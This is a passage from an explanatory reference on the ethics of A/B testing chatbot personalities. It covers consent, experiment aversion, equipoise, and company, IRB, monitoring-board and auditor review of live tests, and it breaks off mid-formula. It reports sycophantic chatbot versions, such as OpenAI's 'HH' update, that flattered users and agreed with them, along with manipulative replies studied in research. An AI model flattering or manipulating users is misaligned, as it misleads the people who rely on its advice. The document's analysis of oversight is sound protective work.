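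Knowing about a test may change how people behave in it. Researchers can measure this by adding a group that knows only that a study is under way. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes an experiment that did this with American state legislators. Some got a letter warning that fact-checkers might expose false statements, some got a neutral letter about a study of politicians' accuracy, and some got no letter. In a chatbot test, giving every group the same notice would remove only part of the problem, because a warning about flattery would make people discount praise mainly in the group that receives more of it.

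Finally, constant requests for consent wear people out. The nearest evidence comes from cookie banners. In *Designing Consent*, a field experiment that randomly varied these banners, users accepted all cookies more than half the time even without manipulative design. Many closed the banner without choosing, and hiding options behind extra clicks strongly changed what people picked. If a chatbot asked for consent every week, many of the answers would be poor evidence of what people wanted. This is a good reason to ask rarely, but it doesn't justify never asking.

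Asking for consent may also wrongly shift responsibility from companies to users. Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* that generative AI is an experiment on the whole of society, while much regulation leaves individuals responsible for their own safety. A company whose users had clicked "I agree" could likewise blame them for any harm its test caused them.

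### Is the objection to testing an illusion?

In the first of Meyer and colleagues' 16 studies, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. One group read that the director would print the precautions on every doctor's badge, another that he or she would hang posters in every treatment room, and a third that the director would run an experiment, assigning patients at random to one method or the other. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

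Across all 16 studies, 5,873 people judged decisions in nine areas, including self-driving cars, retirement plans and poverty relief. They usually rated an experiment comparing two policies lower than either policy on its own, though not when the subject was a basic income. Science education made almost no difference to the ratings, and health workers reacted much as the public did.

None of the descriptions specified whether anyone would ask for consent. In the four experiments where the team analysed people's explanations, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made the same complaint, although the policy would also have affected people who had not agreed to it.

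Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn came to the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2019). In six studies, they asked people to judge either changes in a company's policy or experiments that tested those changes. If people found all the policies acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even when it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. If they found one policy unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself. In an interview for Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gave the example of an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. He said people don't mind a test of a €5 reward but hate a test of a fine, because they hate the fine itself.

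In *Experimentation Aversion*, the same three researchers (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) also give a statistical reason to doubt the A/B illusion. They imagine a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30%, but an experiment that hands out both at random is objectionable to 60%, even though nobody in the example dislikes experiments. To find out whether people do, researchers have to compare each person's rating of the experiment with that person's rating of the policy they like less.

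Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the comparison by pairing ratings from different people, using new data on how closely one person's two ratings normally agree. In the seven areas they reanalysed, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They didn't reanalyse the two medical areas, but objected to how Meyer's team had described them. In the infection story, for example, only the director who ran the experiment seemed to be withholding a life-saving reminder from some patients for no good reason.

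Meyer's team then tested this directly in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), which had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them in one of five scenarios. In every scenario except self-driving cars, people on average rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. Overall, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. While 44% ranked the experiment as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it as the best.

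Later replications have not settled whether people are averse to experiments. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis found an aversion in only one of seven studies, an exact repeat of one of Meyer's. In the other six, they changed the wording, the countries and the ways of answering. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the team changed too many things at once to tell which mattered, and that some of its measures did show aversion.

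Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both alternatives. People were least averse to trials of COVID drugs and vaccines, perhaps because they accepted that no expert yet knew the answer. They also mention separate work in which telling people that participants had consented reduced the objections but did not remove them. In its *Reply to Vogt et al* (2024), Mazar's team was still disputing what it means for such a finding to generalise.

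People's views on whether an experiment is appropriate may differ from their choices. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about two ways to promote a scheme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% picked an experiment as the morally best option. In a second group, where each person's choice had a chance of deciding what happened to 200 households, 72% chose the experiment. However, they were choosing for other people, and some could later earn money by predicting the results, so their choices don't show that they would want a company to experiment on them without asking.

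These findings conflict less than the articles' titles suggest. Some of the original effect came from people who disliked one of the policies. Heck and colleagues ruled out that explanation and still found an aversion, mostly among a large minority, though its size varies with the subject and the wording. The stakes may also matter. Heck and colleagues describe Mislavsky's examples as low-stakes corporate tests, while many of their own involve medicine. A chatbot is a corporate product that people consult about their health and marriages, so it is unclear which results apply to it. No known study of this kind has covered a chatbot's personality.

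A survey also wouldn't settle what companies owe people. Someone who demands consent for a test but not for a release is inconsistent, but could fix this by demanding it for both. Meyer and colleagues themselves say it is often "perfectly reasonable" to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. Some people may also have a consistent reason to object only to the test. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* explains that randomisation treats equal people unequally, and that some of those who got nothing in trials in Kenya and South Africa resented it. A chatbot's tone matters much less than money, but two friends who compared notes might still feel that one of them had been treated unfairly.

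### Whether equipoise holds

Meyer's argument applies only if neither version is known to be worse, a condition called equipoise. Disagreements about consent are therefore often about whether the company can honestly claim equipoise.

Equipoise requires uncertainty about which version is better for users. Before the HH test, OpenAI presumably didn't know which version would bring more people back, but that uncertainty concerned the company's interests. A company also can't claim equipoise if it could easily resolve the uncertainty beforehand. If it can measure in the laboratory whether a warmer version also agrees with users more often, it has to do that first.

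Equipoise can also hold on average but not for everyone. Meyer and colleagues mention the trial that compared removing a breast with removing only the tumour. Even if doctors did not know which operation saved more lives, many women would have had a strong preference. A chatbot's tone is a far less serious matter, but some people find a warm chatbot cloying and others find a brisk one cold. This is a reason to let people opt out even when experts don't favour either version.

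In a test of the brisk reply against the warm one, the woman with the resignation email would get the same advice either way. The experiments so far suggest that warmth without added agreement has small effects, some good and some bad, so equipoise plausibly holds for most users. Asking each of them for consent would make the results less accurate and protect them from very little. A general notice with a lasting opt-out lets users who object avoid the tests, without making everyone else read a consent form.

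Now suppose that the second version urges her to send the email tonight, and that the company wants to know whether such replies increase return visits. Given the experiments on quarrels, the company has good reason to expect worse advice from this version, and its only real uncertainty is whether return visits will rise. Both sides of the dispute over the A/B illusion give grounds for objecting to this test. Meyer's defence of testing doesn't cover a treatment known to be inferior, and Simonsohn advises companies to leave objectionable policies out of their tests.

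Consent alone would not make that test acceptable, because a woman who had agreed to take part could still be talked into resigning. Researchers with a good reason to study sycophancy, such as learning how to prevent the damage it does, can recruit people who know that the chatbot may mislead them, keep the conversations short and explain everything afterwards. Measuring return visits does not justify the same risk.

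Many tests fall between these two. For these, Simonsohn suggests asking a sample of users whether each version would be acceptable outside an experiment. This costs little and reveals nothing to the people in the test. The company should ask users whether they want a chatbot that tells them they are right when they are wrong, rather than show them sample replies, because they may well choose the flattering ones, as they do in ratings.

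### Forms of consent

Companies can ask for consent in several ways, some of which avoid most of the problems above. The table compares five forms of consent, along with debriefing, which is not consent but can make up for some of what users did not know.

| Form | What users learn | Bias it brings | Tests it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service only | Almost nothing | None | Layout, speed and other changes that don't affect advice or feelings |
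| General notice with a lasting opt-out | That the company tests tone, and how to refuse | Small, if few people opt out | Two plausible tones |
| One-time agreement to a class of tests | What may change, by how much and for how long | Moderate, since it omits people who refuse or ignore the question | Bigger changes, such as a new persona, with low expected risk |
| Opt-in pool | That they will get unfinished versions | Large, since enthusiasts join | Early trials to find obvious faults |
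| Specific consent | The purpose, length and risks of one test | Large, and knowing may change behaviour | Versions that may be worse for users |
| Debriefing afterwards | Which version they had, and why | None during the test | Any test that kept something important secret |

The main difference between an opt-out and a one-time agreement is that people who don't answer are included in the test only under the opt-out. The cookie experiment suggests this group could be large, so a company that counted silence as agreement would need to show the notice prominently and make refusing as easy as accepting. A user who has refused once should also not have to refuse again for each new model.

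A notice would meet a demand among users. Straub reports in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* that nearly 40% of users considered transparency the most important factor in social media experiments, a larger share than chose any other factor. The notice could be short, for example: "We sometimes compare different tones by giving them to different people. You can turn this off in settings."

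How a company explains its uncertainty may affect who agrees to take part. A summary of Meyer's talk by Rethinking Clinical Trials, a site for medical researchers, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. This may put people off, since *Study design factors influencing patients’ willingness to participate in clinical research* found that patients were less willing to join a hypothetical study when its description expressed equipoise, or uncertainty about which option is better. The company should still tell users that it doesn't know, because they can't make an informed choice if they think it does.

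Specific consent gives users the most information but usually loses the most participants. Most of the people enrolled in the consented trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab didn't finish it. Medical researchers can reduce the resulting bias by assigning people at random first, then asking for consent only from those who would get the new treatment. A chatbot company could pick 200,000 users, invite half of them at random to try a new personality, and leave the other half with their current one.

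Analysts would then compare everyone invited, including those who said no, with everyone not invited, so that the two groups remain alike on average. This dilutes the measured effect. If half of those invited accept, a gain of 0.6 percentage points among them appears as 0.3 points across everyone invited. Measuring an effect half as large with the same relative precision takes about four times as many people, which is a serious difficulty for a hospital but a minor one for a service with millions of users.

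*Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials*, a survey about imaginary trials of a common food supplement, found that most of the public considered this kind of design ethical, though fewer were comfortable with it. The company would still be studying the people it did not invite, so those people should at least have seen the general notice.

Debriefing users after a test comes too late to let them refuse, but they can still reconsider advice they received or ask the company to delete their data. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, cite an estimate that fewer than 30% of papers mention any debriefing. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends debriefing for sensitive subjects when telling people beforehand would distort the results.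 Testing a chatbot's tone on people who discuss their illnesses would fit that description.

### Letting users choose a personality

If users pick the chatbot's personality themselves, the company has less need to experiment on them. The company can also let them go back to an earlier version. According to Axios, OpenAI kept the previous version available to paying subscribers for three months after releasing GPT-5.1 so that they could compare the two. Free users didn't get that option.

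Letting users choose a personality can't fully replace testing, because people who choose "Friendly" differ from people who don't. A company could address this by randomly varying the order of the options. Suppose 30% of new users choose "Friendly" when it is at the top of the list and 20% when it is at the bottom. If the first group's return rate is 0.05 points higher, and the order has no other effect on returns, then "Friendly" raised returns by 0.5 points (0.05 divided by 0.10) among people whose choice depended on the order. Nobody would get a personality they had not picked. But the difference between the two groups is only a tenth of the effect on those people, so the company would need about 100 times as many users as in an ordinary A/B test.

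A personality label such as "Friendly" also leaves much of the chatbot's behavior unspecified. A user who chooses it has not asked the chatbot to approve of his business plan, and the company still has to decide how often the chatbot should disagree with him. If the company tests a more flattering version of "Friendly", it needs consent as much as it would to test a change to the default personality. It should exclude users who have chosen a personality from other tests, because they have already said what they want.

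### Minors and people in crisis

Teenagers may understand a notice and still judge the risk poorly. The usual solution is to ask a parent as well, but a request about tests of "emotional tone" might reveal to a father that his daughter confides in the chatbot, perhaps about him. Companies should therefore leave minors out of tests that need specific consent, unless the test is meant to make the chatbot safer for minors and an independent committee has agreed on how to involve parents. If companies excluded minors from all tests, however, they would release versions to teenagers that they had tried only on adults.

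People in crisis need a different rule, because nobody can identify them in advance. Straub and colleagues criticise ethics rules that treat vulnerability as a fixed label for certain groups, and prefer to ask which situations make someone vulnerable. They cite an analysis that found 68 categories of vulnerable people in official documents from 107 countries. A man who agreed to a test of chatbot tone may be suicidal two months later, and asking for his consent in the middle of a conversation about that would be useless and possibly cruel.

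Protection for users in crisis should therefore depend on what happens in the conversation rather than on earlier consent. When signs of a crisis appear, the chatbot should stop using the experimental version and respond in the way the company has checked most carefully. It should avoid an abrupt change of manner, since suddenly turning cold could make things worse. The company would learn less about how the new version behaves in a crisis, but it can study that with simulated conversations and clinicians before any user depends on the new version.

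## Who could review the tests?

No single body could review the tests well. A company's own staff can review a test quickly and see all the data, but they work for the people who want to run it. Outsiders are more independent, but they are slower and usually see only what the company shows them. The most promising arrangement divides the work among employees who screen every test, an outside ethics committee that approves the risky ones, an independent board that watches results as they come in, and an auditor who later checks a log of all tests.

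### Committees of employees

*Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013) is the best-known proposal for how companies could review their own research. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought university rules would not suit companies, which have to work fast, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. He suggested that a government agency or the industry itself commission a statement of principles, as Congress had done with the Belmont Report. Every company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees from fields such as law and engineering. The committee would follow fixed rules, quickly approving projects that were clearly meant to benefit consumers and examining the rest more closely. As an example of a project that needed closer review, Calo gave a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through commercials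 before they demand a refund.

He hoped companies would accept this because it could prevent scandals, make their research more legitimate and perhaps protect them from FTC action. But he called it a thought experiment and expected it to be "rife with opportunities to pervert and game the system".

The fast track would be especially easy to misuse with chatbots, because a company can sincerely describe almost any new personality as meant to benefit users. OpenAI could have described HH, its sycophantic update of April 2025, that way. A better rule would depend on how the new version behaves, for example whether it agrees with people more often.

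Neither the statement of principles nor the protection from the FTC is known to have followed. Privacy researchers developed the idea in papers such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule*. *Beyond IRBs* (Gray, 2015) describes a workshop where more than 60 academics and industry researchers discussed company review. The 2021 version of the DETOUR Act would have made similar boards compulsory. Some companies built their own review systems, and *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) presents the process at Microsoft's research division.

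Facebook's review system is the best documented. The company announced it in October 2014, after the row over its experiment with emotional posts, and said it would cover internal work as well as research for publication. Jackman (2016) described the process in *Research review at Facebook*. Employees had to submit every proposal to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine tests, such as a change to a button's size. Studies of particular groups or deeply personal subjects went to five reviewers with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. They weighed the benefits against the risks and could consult outsiders. The research could start only when all five agreed.

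Each of the five reviewers had a veto, but a manager who regarded a warmer chatbot as an ordinary product improvement could have approved the test without them. All five were employees, and the Benton Institute noted that Facebook declined to name them. Rey Junco, a professor at Iowa State University, said the board needed someone "who can't get fired", according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You*.

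When Facebook first promised more review, the Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health law centre at Harvard, wrote that nobody could judge the panel without knowing who was on it and when it would waive consent. Jackman's account does not fully answer these questions. It doesn't give figures on how many proposals the group rejected or changed, or describe any monitoring after a study began. It is also unclear whether the group still existed when Meta tested its AI characters.

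Later testimony suggests a different danger, that a company's lawyers may block or alter research. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that company lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he wrote that they blocked some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and that they edited the results in nearly all his reports after 2021. Meta denied that its lawyers could reject research or had edited results, and said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. In September 2021, Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether Meta should stop studying harm to users' mental health, according to documents released in 2026 and described in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and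 Swift, 2026).

None of this evidence is about the five reviewers, and asking whether to stop research is not the same as stopping it. But if Sattizahn is right, a reviewer whose job is to protect the company may make a test look safer by preventing anyone from measuring its harm. So internal reviewers should not be able to remove a harm metric from a test without telling someone outside the company.

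AI companies also review models before launch, but usually to decide whether everyone should get a version, and by then some users may have been talking to it for weeks. In OpenAI's case, the Model Behavior team recognised the problem with HH and managers overruled the team, so an outside reviewer would have helped mainly by being harder to overrule.

### Commercial IRBs

A commercial IRB is an independent firm that reviews research for a fee. One of them, WCG, approved the trial of ChatGPT's voices that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran. Under the Common Rule, an IRB needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. It can suspend or withdraw its approval after a study has begun, but it normally relies on researchers to report problems rather than monitor the data itself.

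The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that commercial IRBs compete on speed and service while meeting the same rules as university committees. It also says they are free of pressure from a university's leadership and gain experience by reviewing many similar studies. But that experience is mostly in medicine. The compliance chief of Advarra, a commercial IRB, argues in PRIM&R's *Institutional Review Boards* that the review criteria are flexible and have already worked for organ transplants and digital research. Even so, a committee would need laboratory results, and someone able to interpret them, to tell whether a warmer version of a chatbot also flatters people more.

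The main weakness of commercial review is that the company pays the reviewer and can take its next study elsewhere. The usual safeguards are to charge the same fee whatever the decision, keep sales staff away from reviewers, exclude members with a stake in the study and seek accreditation. These measures prevent a client from buying a particular approval, but a firm known for strictness may still lose customers, and an AI company that runs dozens of tests a year would be a valuable one. A regulator or industry body could remove the pressure to be lenient by assigning each test to a committee from an approved pool.

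In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent three commercial IRBs a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it. One fake study can't show how often such firms make mistakes, and the usual measures of quality don't either. According to Coons, many IRBs judge themselves by accreditation, compliance, training, the satisfaction of researchers and members, and speed. A committee could do well on all of these and still approve harmful studies.

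WCG approved the ChatGPT trial, but all the participants had consented, so the approval is little evidence of how WCG would treat an A/B test. OpenAI is not known to have asked any IRB to approve a secret test of ChatGPT's personality.

### Advisory councils

OpenAI announced a council of outside experts in October 2025, in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*. Its members study subjects such as child development, mental health and how people relate to technology. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the council had eight members in early 2026, but a later copy of OpenAI's announcement lists six. Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology, is one of those missing. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* had named him as a member at the start. OpenAI has given no known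 explanation for the change.

The council's job is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It holds recurring meetings, and individual members helped OpenAI word the messages that tell parents their teenager may be in distress. But OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make", and the council's published remit does not include seeing a list of A/B tests or their results, or voting on the tests.

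A dispute in January 2026 showed the limits of the council's power. OpenAI briefed the council on "adult mode", a plan to allow erotic chats, and the members unanimously opposed it. They warned that people could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarised Wall Street Journal reporting.

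OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from all three groups. OpenAI also had a technical reason to wait, because its age detection had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. The council got the result it wanted, but outsiders can't tell how much its advice contributed.

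A council like this meets too rarely to approve individual tests. It could instead help decide what all tests should measure, for example by defining the signs that a user is becoming dependent. In August 2026 OpenAI began working with the American Psychological Association on young people's use of AI, as it announced in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI*. That arrangement could supply similar expertise, but it is not a review of tests either.

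### Monitoring boards

Large clinical trials often have an independent monitoring board of doctors, statisticians and sometimes an ethicist. The board sees each group's results while the trial is running, which the researchers usually don't. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. In 2002 the board of the Women's Health Initiative recommended ending a trial of combined hormone therapy about three years early, after breast cancer was found to be more common among women on the therapy than among those not on it.

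No AI company is known to have such a board for its live tests. A board could not meet about every two-week test, but one standing board could use software to monitor them all. Before each test, it would approve the harm metrics and the results that should trigger an alarm.

Choosing those triggers is difficult. Suppose a company runs 40 two-week tests a year and checks five harm metrics in each test every day, which makes 2,800 checks. The software raises an alarm whenever the new version does worse by a margin that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Even if every version were harmless, the software would raise about 140 false alarms a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would reduce that to about three, but the software would miss more real harm.

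In an earlier example, a new version raised the number of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 70 to 105 in groups of 100,000. A single check at the 5% limit would detect an increase of that size about 84% of the time, and one at the 0.1% limit only a third of the time.

The board could use both limits. If a result crossed the looser one, a clinician would examine a sample of conversations, with privacy safeguards. If a result crossed the stricter one, the test would automatically stop accepting new users until the board had met. For the most serious harms, the board could pause a test on weaker evidence, because a missed danger could harm someone far more than a needless pause of a few days would harm the company.

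A standing board would also have the advantage of seeing many tests together. If four tests of warmer versions each produced 70 cases in one arm and 105 in the other, each product team might dismiss the difference in its own test. The combined totals would be 280 and 420, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The board could also notice that the same people had been in several tests in a row.

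Monitoring boards in medicine usually make recommendations, which the trial's sponsor can reject. A chatbot company could agree in advance to pause a test if its board decided it should, and appoint members for fixed terms so that it couldn't dismiss strict ones. The board would still depend on what the company measured. If it had seen only thumbs ratings and return visits, it would have found little wrong with HH. It would also miss any harm that appeared after a test had ended.

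### Regulators and outside auditors

Regulators are harder for a company to ignore, but they usually act after harm has occurred. The FTC and the EU's AI Office can both demand documents, but they have to know what to ask for. A log would help by listing each test's versions, dates, number of users, reviewers, harm metrics, results and final decision. The software that assigns users to versions should create each entry automatically, so that nobody can run a test without leaving a record.

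An auditor could check a random sample of the log instead of all of it. Suppose a company ran 400 tests in a year and skipped the required review in 20 of them. An auditor who checked 40 tests at random would have almost a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Sampling works only if the auditor chooses the sample and can compare the log with the company's other records.

OpenAI has recently let outsiders examine some of its confidential safety work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations that would send staff to work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that for six weeks from early December, its staff can examine some of OpenAI's internal evaluations for problems such as deception and manipulation, along with transcripts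 from earlier training and evaluation. Transluce takes no payment. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and it will publish its requests and any refusals.

OpenAI also approves the assessors and can ask them to remove confidential information from their public report. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take complaints to that committee.

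Critics think the access is too narrow. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the assessments, for which no standards yet exist. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the voluntary programme but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise.

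Transluce's terms don't mention A/B tests, so the pilot matters here mainly as a precedent. It weakens the argument that trade secrets make outside review impossible, and it shows which terms would have to change for an audit of live tests. Staff discussed HH's sycophancy in a Slack channel, so an auditor who couldn't read Slack might have missed the best evidence. Transluce also isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule for live tests could hide every version that a company tried on users and then dropped, including those it dropped because they did harm.

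### Combining the reviewers

The ratings below assume that each body works as described above. They are judgments, since nobody has compared these bodies on tests of chatbots.

| Reviewer | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Access to data | Power to stop a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee committee | Low | Hours or days | Strong on the product | Potentially complete | Yes, unless managers overrule it |
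| Commercial IRB | Moderate, since the company pays | Days or weeks | Strong on research ethics | The plan and reported problems | Yes, if the company has agreed to be bound |
| Advisory council | Moderate, since the company picks members | Occasional meetings | Strong on mental health | What the company presents | None |
| Monitoring board | High, if members have fixed terms | Immediate, with automatic pauses | Strong on statistics and medicine | Results during the test | Only if the company grants it |
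| Auditor with a log | High, if the company can't choose the sample | Months | Depends on the auditor | Records of all tests | None |
| Regulator | High | Months or years | Often limited | What it can demand by law | Yes, but usually too late |

An employee committee should see every test, because nobody else could keep up with them all. It would approve those that can't affect advice or feelings and send the rest to an outside IRB, which could approve a series of similar tests at once. A monitoring board would then watch the tests that went ahead. The employee committee might still approve a risky test as routine, so the auditor would check a sample of the tests that the IRB never saw. A regulator would have to make companies keep the log and punish those that falsify it.

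This would be too much for a small company to do alone, but it could share an IRB and a monitoring board with others. Review would also slow a large company somewhat, mostly on tests that might change what people believe or how they feel.

No one knows whether any of this would reduce harm. Companies don't publish how many tests their reviewers refuse, and researchers still disagree about how to tell whether an IRB protects anyone. To find out, researchers could repeat the GAO's undercover test openly, giving the same 20 test plans to several employee committees and commercial IRBs and counting how many each approved. A few of the plans would involve chatbot versions already known to be harmful, such as HH.

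## What should a review require before a test begins?

Reviewers should consider how each version is likely to affect the people who get it, and require more of the company as the likely harm grows. The criteria below are this reference's proposal. No company or regulator is known to have adopted them, although companies and researchers already use most of the methods they draw on.

### Sorting tests by their likely effect

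Every test would belong to one of three tiers:

- Routine tests change layout, length or speed and leave the chatbot's advice as it was.
- Elevated tests change warmth, agreement, emotional expression or anything else that may affect users' feelings or decisions. Tests of companion personas also belong here.
- Specific-consent tests include at least one arm that the company has reason to expect will be worse for users.

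The company's purpose doesn't affect the tier, because users get the same replies whether the team calls a new personality a quality improvement or a retention experiment. Reviewers also can't rely on the team's guess about how much will change. OpenAI expected HH to be "a fairly subtle update", according to the post that Willison discussed.

The company should therefore measure agreement in the laboratory before reviewers choose a tier. Naveed and Fain tested their personas on published collections of prompts, which the company could also use. One contains accounts of the same conflict from opposite sides, so a chatbot that clears both narrators of blame is probably siding with whoever is speaking. Another contains requests for feedback on the same piece of work, which vary in whether the user claims to have written it. A third contains challenges to the chatbot's answers, to test whether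 it abandons correct ones. If a candidate does clearly worse than the current version on such tests, its live test needs specific consent.

Short exchanges like these can miss problems that build up over time. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, Frances (2026) interviewed two software specialists, Monperrus and Stenqvist, who propose simulating patients with conditions such as psychosis or an eating disorder and testing the chatbot over 20, 50 or 100 exchanges. A chatbot may respond well to the first mention of suicide but give in as the patient keeps pushing. Monperrus and Stenqvist hope to sell this testing as a service. As of February 2026 they had not yet validated it with clinicians, so a good score would be weak evidence by itself.

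OpenAI already uses difficult conversations in a similar way. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. According to OpenAI's automated graders, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary use. But the company could find a gap that large without a live test on users.

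When laboratory results are missing or unclear, reviewers should choose the higher tier. Otherwise a team could get lighter review by not measuring anything.

### What each tier requires

| | Routine | Elevated | Specific consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Terms of service | Prominent notice and lasting opt-out; one-time agreement for a new persona | Informed consent to this test |
| Exclusions | None | People who have opted out or chosen a personality; minors until adults' results are in | Minors, and volunteers who report a current crisis |
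| Harm metrics | Factual errors, missing warnings | Sycophancy, signs of crisis, poor replies to people in crisis, loneliness, dependence | The same, plus distress and false beliefs after each session |
| Maximum exposure | 10% of users for four weeks | 50,000 people per arm in the first week, then only as many as the harm metrics need; four weeks in all | Usually under 1,000 people, for an hour or less |
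| Stopping rule | Automatic return to the old version if errors rise | Automatic pause for large harms, clinical review for smaller ones | The same, and participants can leave at any moment |
| Follow-up | None | Survey at the end and a month later | Survey a week and a month later |
| Debriefing | None | An entry in the user's settings after the test | Full explanation at once, with corrections |
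| Publication | Yearly number of tests | Summary within six months, including versions the company dropped | Plan and full results |

The consent requirements should depend on how much people lose by not knowing about a test. They lose little when only the headings change, but a great deal when the chatbot may mislead them. Before showing people manipulative chatbot behaviour, researchers in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) warned them that some replies might be misleading or emotionally manipulative. Participants could skip any scenario they found objectionable, though none did.

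The exclusions protect people who have refused, have already made a choice or may judge the risks poorly. Minors can join an elevated test after adults have tried the version, because if minors were excluded, teenagers would receive it with no evidence about how it affects them. If anyone shows signs of a crisis, the chatbot should switch to its most thoroughly checked version.

The harm metrics cover both what the chatbot does and what happens to users. A rise in sycophancy can show up within days, while loneliness may take weeks to change. A company can measure sycophancy during a live test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that early A/B tests of the main model, using a random sample of replies, found 69% less sycophancy than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paid users. OpenAI had no such measure when it tested HH a few months earlier.

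Exposure limits matter because laboratory tests will sometimes miss a serious fault. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a similar precaution in software engineering, a "partial and time-limited deployment" that helps engineers decide whether to continue the release. The limit of 1,000 people in the strictest tier is realistic because the experiments on quarrels found clear effects with about 800 people each.

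A review should require follow-up surveys because effects can outlast a test. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group was less lonely at the end, with an estimated effect of 0.10. Two weeks after they resumed using AI, the estimate was 0.16. The difference between those estimates could be due to chance, but the study shows that surveying a few hundred people can reveal a change that usage logs don't record. It compared using AI with not using it, so it doesn't show that a change of tone would affect loneliness as much.

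Debriefing gives people a chance to reconsider advice. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gave some participants a false description of the model they were using, then revealed in a debriefing that it was false. Participants had agreed beforehand to interact with a language model and to have their conversations analysed. A chatbot company can likewise wait until afterwards to tell people which version they had. In the strictest tier, it should tell them immediately afterwards, before they act on a misleading reply.

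If people may become attached to a version, the review should require a plan for ending the test. Some users of AI companions grieve when an update changes the companion's personality, according to a study reported by Boles (2026) in *Chatbot attachment issues*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that companies should give people at least several months to move away from a model before withdrawing it. A company testing a companion persona should tell users the end date at the start and let them keep the persona for a while after the test, unless it has proved harmful.

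A company should also publish its results for the versions it dropped. If a warmer voice made lonely people lonelier and the company told nobody, a competitor might repeat the test on its own users.

### How many users it takes to detect a rare harm

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version raises the number of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of weekly users gives a starting rate, and a rise of one fifth would take it to 0.084%. The usual formula for the number of users needed in each arm is:

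n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms, 0.0007 and 0.00084. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is:

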